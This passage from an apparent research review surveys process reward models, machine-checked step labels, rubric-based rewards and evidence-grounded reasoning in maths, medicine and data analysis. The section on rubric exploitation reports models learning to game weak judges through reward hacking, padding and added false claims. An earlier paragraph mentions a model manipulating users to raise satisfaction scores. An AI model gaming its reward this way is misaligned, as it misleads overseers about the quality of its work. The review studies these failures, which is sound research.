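| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |

Chi and Wang take the gap between the columns as a sign that finding the first error requires more than judging steps one by one. For the two best models, though, most of the gap could arise simply because mistakes add up over several steps. To find an error at the fourth step, a model has to judge four steps correctly in a row. The chance of this is 56% at GPT-5's accuracy per step and 78% at Gemini's.

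### Proofs checked in Lean

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, use models' own errors instead of inserting them. They gave Claude models theorem statements, many of them hard, and asked for a proof of each in which every sentence comes with a matching step in Lean. The model wrote the whole proof without seeing Lean's output. They labelled the steps before the first one that Lean rejected as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The dataset has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them with an error, and 152,005 labelled steps.

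Lean may reject a badly written formal step whose English version is sound, the same translation problem that arises with formal logic. A second model call therefore classified each failure as a mistake in mathematics or in formalisation. Claude Opus 5 then read samples of the rejected steps without seeing their labels. In four classes of mostly formalisation failures, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, and the researchers removed these classes from the dataset. They kept the mathematical classes, although Claude had also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest. The label on an English step can therefore be wrong even though Lean checks the formal step exactly.

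Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran the fairest comparison in this area. They trained Qwen3-4B on their own data and, separately, on PRM800K's human labels, with the same method and number of updates. These judges write out their reasoning before labelling the steps. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, a much larger model that they prompted without further training.

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
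|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out proofs from the same source, every step right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify, difficult open-ended maths | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| Olympiad proofs graded by people | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench, first error found | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench, F₁ | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

Lean labels gave better results than human labels on four of the five tests, but on ProcessBench they hardly improved on the untrained model, while human labels added almost nine points. This pattern matches the type of text in the training data, since PRM800K contains short solutions like those in ProcessBench and the Lean data contains proofs like those in the first three tests. The two sources also treat missing justifications differently. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a judge on the same proofs with labels from a language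 model, so the gain could come from training on proofs rather than from the Lean labels.

The practical benefit was small. When each judge picked one of 16 olympiad proofs, the Lean-trained judge chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the judge trained on human labels and 32.4% for random choice.

### How much the exact labels transfer

The four datasets differ in where their errors come from and in what the researchers compared them with.

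| Source of labels | Origin of the errors | Form of the text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 and Isabelle | Models' own | Formal notation | Same model, untrained |
| Planning program | Random actions | English templates | Same ordinary data, no planning data |
| Prover and inserted errors | Templates | Prose written from formulas | Same model, untrained |
| Lean | Models' own | Mathematical prose | Equal training on human labels |

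In every case, training on machine-checked steps improved judgment of some text that no program had checked. However, the evidence that the exactness of the labels helps is weak, because only the Lean study compared equal amounts of training, and it changed the kind of text along with the labels.

The artificial errors don't look much like the ones models make. In more than half of Chi and Wang's examples, the error is reading "exactly one" as "both or neither" or as "at least one", or confusing "and" with "or". In iGSM, most invalid traces that passed the surface checks used the wrong quantity in an otherwise correct calculation. The closest equivalents in Chi and Wang's data, dropped conditions and missing prerequisites, make up 14% of the examples. Judges trained only on planning steps and judges trained only on inserted errors both scored below 20 on ProcessBench, although they started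 from different models. Planning data worked much better when combined with solutions that models had written in ordinary language.

Claude Fable 5.1 scores 84.7 on ProcessBench, which uses errors that models made themselves, but it finds the first error in fewer than half of the solutions in PRMBench, where GPT-4o inserted the errors. Some of the inserted errors may be hard to find, but about a quarter of the cases involve redundant or circular steps, which a judge asked whether steps are correct might reasonably accept.

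The four studies tested their new PRMs on finished solutions, and none trained a model against them. The Skywork experiment shows that a PRM can be insensitive to wording in finished solutions and still reward it during training. Researchers could use a generated task to test PRMs directly as training rewards. They could train one PRM on solver labels and another on labels from sampled continuations, then use each as the only reward for a model that writes its proofs in prose. The generator's checker could count the valid steps as the scores from both PRMs rise.

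## Open-ended domains without checkable steps

A 70-year-old woman takes a blood thinner because an irregular heartbeat raises her risk of a stroke. She develops a bleeding stomach ulcer, and her doctors stop the drug and treat the ulcer. When should she restart the drug? A model can reason about this question step by step, and a doctor can judge the reasoning, but nobody can write a step checker for it. The table shows what is missing.

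| What formal tasks have | Why the medical question lacks it |
|---|---|
| An agreed list of premises | Her notes, clinical trials, guidelines and general medical knowledge may all matter, and nobody can list the relevant facts in advance |
| A rule for when a step follows | "She has just had a bleed, so she should wait longer" is reasonable, but learning that she had a stroke last year could overturn it |
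| A single right answer | One careful doctor might restart the drug after a week and another after two |
| A tight link between wrong steps and wrong answers | A model that believes blood thinners have no effect on ulcers could still recommend waiting a week |

A solver can check a deduction against its cited premises alone, because adding premises can't make a valid deduction invalid. But a new fact can make a medical or legal argument fail, so a checker would have to know every relevant fact before approving a step.

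### Whether wrong steps still spoil answers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in maths than in other domains, because a wrong step in maths usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. Their example is a model that manipulates its users, who then report greater satisfaction. They recommend process feedback where the outcome has no reliable and complete measure, but those are often the domains where steps are hardest to check.

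Nobody seems to have measured the link in the same way across domains, so their expectation about how domains compare remains untested. Even in maths, the link is loose on hard problems, where many correct olympiad answers come with invalid traces. Outside maths, there is some evidence that an outcome reward can make steps worse. *GRACE* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether each step is faithful to a given text. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward for answers alone improved its answers but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge model, and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a PRM trained on the benchmark's step labels gave better answers and more faithful steps than the answer reward alone, as it also did for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither judge was the PRM used in training, so the gain is unlikely to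 come only from the model learning what that PRM scores highly.

### Step judges outside maths

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PRMs trained on maths can judge reasoning in other subjects. It used MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small model wrote 16 solutions per question, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the PRM's score for its weakest step. The table compares this weighted vote with a simple majority vote for two PRMs, one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and the stronger Qwen PRM.

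| Subject | Majority vote | Change with Math-Shepherd PRM | Change with Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The maths PRMs helped in physics, where much of the reasoning is calculation, and hardly at all in biology or philosophy. Zeng and colleagues then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, VersaPRM beat the majority vote by 7.9%, while the Math-Shepherd PRM beat it by 1.3%, according to their table. In their text, they attribute the 1.3% to the Qwen PRM, which gained even less in the table. If these are percentage points, VersaPRM answered about 11 more of the 145 law questions correctly than the majority vote did, and Math-Shepherd about two more.

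This shows that a PRM can help outside maths, but multiple-choice law questions differ greatly from open-ended ones. Each question has one stored answer, and the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions. VersaPRM may have partly learned to recognise the right option rather than a sound argument for it.

The way the researchers made the labels adds to this doubt. Llama-3.1-70B looked for the first bad step in each of 84,098 solutions, with the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps in its prompt. People who checked 90 of the solutions agreed with 83% of its "no errors" labels and 70% of its "contains an error" labels. Without the answer and the definitions, agreement on the "no errors" group fell to 7%, apparently because the labeller now marked errors in almost every solution it had previously accepted. Zeng and colleagues removed both aids at once,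 so the missing answer may not account for the whole drop. But a question like the one about the blood thinner has no stored answer to give the labeller.

Expert labels avoid that dependence. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions in medicine, maths, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified its errors, so the datasets can test whether a judge rejects a solution for the right reason, as well as whether its verdict is correct. The performance of the leading models of the time varied widely across the datasets, and experts did better than the best model on some tasks.

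Recchia and colleagues chose errors serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion. Their datasets are therefore well suited to testing whether a judge can find the cause of a wrong answer, but much less suited to testing whether it can find bad reasoning behind an acceptable one, such as the false belief about ulcers. The datasets also don't show whether models that learned process supervision from maths or synthetic data can find errors in medicine, law or biology, though the maths PRMs that Zeng and colleagues tested mostly could not.

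### Rubrics instead of a step checker

Since no program can check the steps, researchers have tried several substitutes as training rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. The method in *P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, relies on very little such evidence. It gives the model the correct answer and has it write a reference trace. Each step of a new attempt then earns credit for how much it raises the model's probability of writing the rest of that reference. The only outside evidence is the stored answer, so if the model has learned something false that doesn't affect the answer, the reward may reinforce it.

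A rubric is a list of criteria for one question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, guided by a reference answer. They labelled each criterion essential (weight 1), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). GPT-4o-mini checked which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria as a share of the total weight.

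For the blood thinner, an essential criterion might be to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of another bleed. An important one might be to check that the ulcer is healing, and an optional one might be to mention a drug that protects the stomach. A pitfall might be telling her to take a double dose. A response that misses only the optional criterion scores 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90. If it also states that blood thinners have no effect on ulcers, it still scores 0.90, because no criterion covers that mistake.

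A model writes the criteria for this reward and a model judges responses against them, so only the weighted sum is exact. In the variant that worked best, the sum is also left to the judge, which reads the rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. Compared with a judge that gave a score without a rubric, the best variant achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

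| What guided the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and combining them helped most. But GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gains may come from responses that exploit its mistakes. The multiple-choice gain is harder to explain that way.

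### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They also had three stronger models from different companies grade the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three graders rejected.

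| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement with the graders, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that all graders rejected, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| New credits that all graders rejected, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, then a decline | 0.316, at the end of training |

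With the weaker judge, the model mostly learned late in training to earn credit it didn't deserve. The judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't reveal this. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion or were merely on the same topic, and they inferred claims that the responses never stated. A response that discusses only the stroke risk, for instance, might get credit for weighing it against the risk of a bleed.

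Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside graders. They gave the model the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the time the graders' scores peaked. A team could use it to decide when to stop training against a weak judge, but it would not show which criteria the model was exploiting.

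A stronger judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three graders preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

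The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to accuracy or to things the response should avoid. During training, the responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The recall-only reward in the policy experiment also didn't penalize false or useless additions. A precision term could fix that in the policy experiment, but a rubric's author would have to anticipate every false or useless statement a model might add.

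Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights and retrain, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also used models as graders, though these agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. Each setting had only one training run, but graders without a rubric preferred the original model in all four main runs.

### Judging whether the evidence supports a step

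Some questions come with documents that contain everything needed to answer them, so the premises are known, as they are in synthetic tasks. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used questions that require combining several facts. One asks what year the writer of the song "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. The evidence is that Freddie Mercury wrote it and that he died in 1991. *FaithRL* also made some questions unanswerable by removing a necessary document, so that the correct response was "I don't know".

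Llama-3.3-70B labels each sentence of a trace as supported or unsupported by the evidence. Training reinforces only the supported sentences when a response has a positive advantage, and penalises only the unsupported ones when the advantage is negative. This avoids penalising good steps that precede a wrong answer.

The method also changes the reward for the answer. If the original model is right on a share x of questions and wrong on a share y, the reward is y for a right answer, −x for a wrong one, and zero for an unnecessary "I don't know". Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on about 59% of the training questions and wrong on 16%. At those rates, guessing on an answerable question has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 78% likely to be right.

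The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful change. The next table separates the effects of the method's two parts, with results averaged over three datasets. A correct "I don't know" counts as a right answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step judge only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
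| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the new answer reward. Adding the step judge then recovered most of the lost accuracy. The average also obscures a drop on answerable questions, where GRPO was right 78.2% of the time and the full method 70.7%. The full method made up for this on unanswerable questions, where it scored 94.1% against GRPO's 87.5%. That may be a good trade-off in medicine, but better-supported steps did not make the model better at finding answers.

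The datasets record which facts each question requires, but a model judges whether a sentence matches a fact. Gui and colleagues say the model checks the use of evidence, not logical validity. A trace could state both facts about Freddie Mercury and still draw a false conclusion from them in a sentence the model accepts. Their method also assumes that each question has only one set of necessary facts, but a doctor deciding about the blood thinner could build a good argument from any of several sets.

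A method with the same name, described in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), instead cuts the trace at the first unsupported step and has the model continue from the steps before it. The continuations can then be compared directly.

### Evidence graphs for data analysis

Data analysis mixes interpretation with exact calculation, which a program can check. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes code to analyse tables and records its reasoning as a graph with three kinds of link. The model might, for example, have to report whether a company's sales are recovering.

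| Link | Example | What a program checks | What a model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| From data to a computed value | Sales tables → 12.3 | Whether the code runs and which values it used | Nothing |
| From a value to a claim | 12.3 → "Third-quarter revenue grew 12.3%" | Whether the value exists | Whether the description is true |
| From claims to a new claim | "Revenue grew" → "The company is recovering" | Whether the earlier claims exist | Whether the conclusion follows |

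The second link is easy to get wrong. If the model describes the 12.3 as profit growth, the program still accepts the claim, but a reader can trace it to the code and find the mistake.

The reward is the sum of the share of code that runs, a score for the inferences and a judge's score for the final result. Each inference earns 1 if a model accepts it and −0.5 if not, and the inference score is the average. Padding can raise this average. A single bad inference scores −0.5, but adding four trivial ones that the model accepts raises the average to 0.7. Jin and colleagues do not report whether padding occurred.

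They measured answer quality and the grounding rate, which is the share of claims in an answer that a judge can trace to recorded evidence.

| Training | Overall task score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.42 | 85.29% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 65.35 | 76.46% |
| Imitation, then all three rewards | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| Full method without imitation of complete analyses | 37.78 | 95.01% |

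As in the *GRACE* experiment, an outcome reward alone weakened the support for the answers, and here the answers got worse too. The combined reward improved both, but most of the high grounding rate came from imitation. The rate means little by itself, since the model in the last row supported nearly all its claims but failed most of the tasks.

The fully trained model, with 8 billion parameters, slightly beat Claude Opus 4.5 on overall score (73.68 against 73.22). The 14-point lead in grounding rate that Jin and colleagues report is over Claude. The lead over GPT-5.4, which reached 78.52%, is 9 points. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.4 had learned to record its evidence as a graph.

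### Do the findings carry over?

No study from 2026 appears to have trained a model with process rewards on synthetic tasks and then tested it on open-ended reasoning. The closest is the MIMIC experiment, which used stories built from program runs, but its tests had stored answers. Chi and Wang trained a judge instead of a model that solves problems, and their tests outside maths also had stored answers. The debate about whether such training carries over to open-ended reasoning therefore depends on indirect evidence.

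One view is that scores on artificial tasks mean little in other domains, but that failure patterns and design rules carry over. Padding is the best example. It persisted when models trained on artificial policies explained real ones, and it appeared independently in medical responses from models trained with rubrics. Rewarding only outcomes also damaged the traces both in some mazes and in data analysis. One design rule that follows from the padding results is to penalise unnecessary content as well as reward necessary content, although nobody has yet shown that this repairs a medical rubric.

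There is also evidence that skills learned on synthetic tasks transfer to other tasks. FoVer's judges, trained on formal proofs, improved somewhat on very different benchmarks. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on fictional facts generated from templates improved answers to real questions that require several facts. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports gains on hard maths for a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on puzzles after pretraining. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), training on synthetic logic raised the average score on ordinary benchmarks, but accuracy on the logic problems themselves fell to chance at about three times the training depth. These results strengthen the case for synthetic tasks, but they concern getting more answers right, not whether process rewards produce better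 reasoning.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) comes closer to medicine because some of its synthetic tasks require abduction, or reasoning from observations to an explanation, as a doctor does in diagnosis. Reinforcement learning with a pure outcome reward made the model worse at these tasks. Giving the trace a weight of 0.2 in the reward was enough to reverse the decline. But the study's main results count a success only if the trace also passes a check, so the process reward may again have trained the model on the test criterion. The correct explanation is also known in advance, which is rarely the case when diagnosing a patient.

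The opposing view is that small models on artificial tasks reveal little about large pretrained ones. Recchia and colleagues argue that tasks with generated items probably don't represent the difficult problems for which people will need help overseeing AI. Several results support this view. Irrelevant traces helped small maze models trained from scratch but not a pretrained one. The damage from faulty policy rewards shrank when the researchers reran the experiment with different software. PRMs trained on maths barely helped in law, even though both tests used ordinary language.

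These results are mostly evidence against assuming that the size of an effect, or a judge's skill, will carry over from one setting to another. They are weaker evidence against the claim about failure patterns. Mahmoud and colleagues tested that claim across model sizes by repeating the medical experiment with the weaker judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With both of these models and the original 7-billion-parameter model, about 39% of the new credits were undeserved at the start, and that share rose by about 25 points. The largest model was therefore about as prone to exploiting the judge as the smallest, though all three came from the same family and are much weaker than the best models of 2026.
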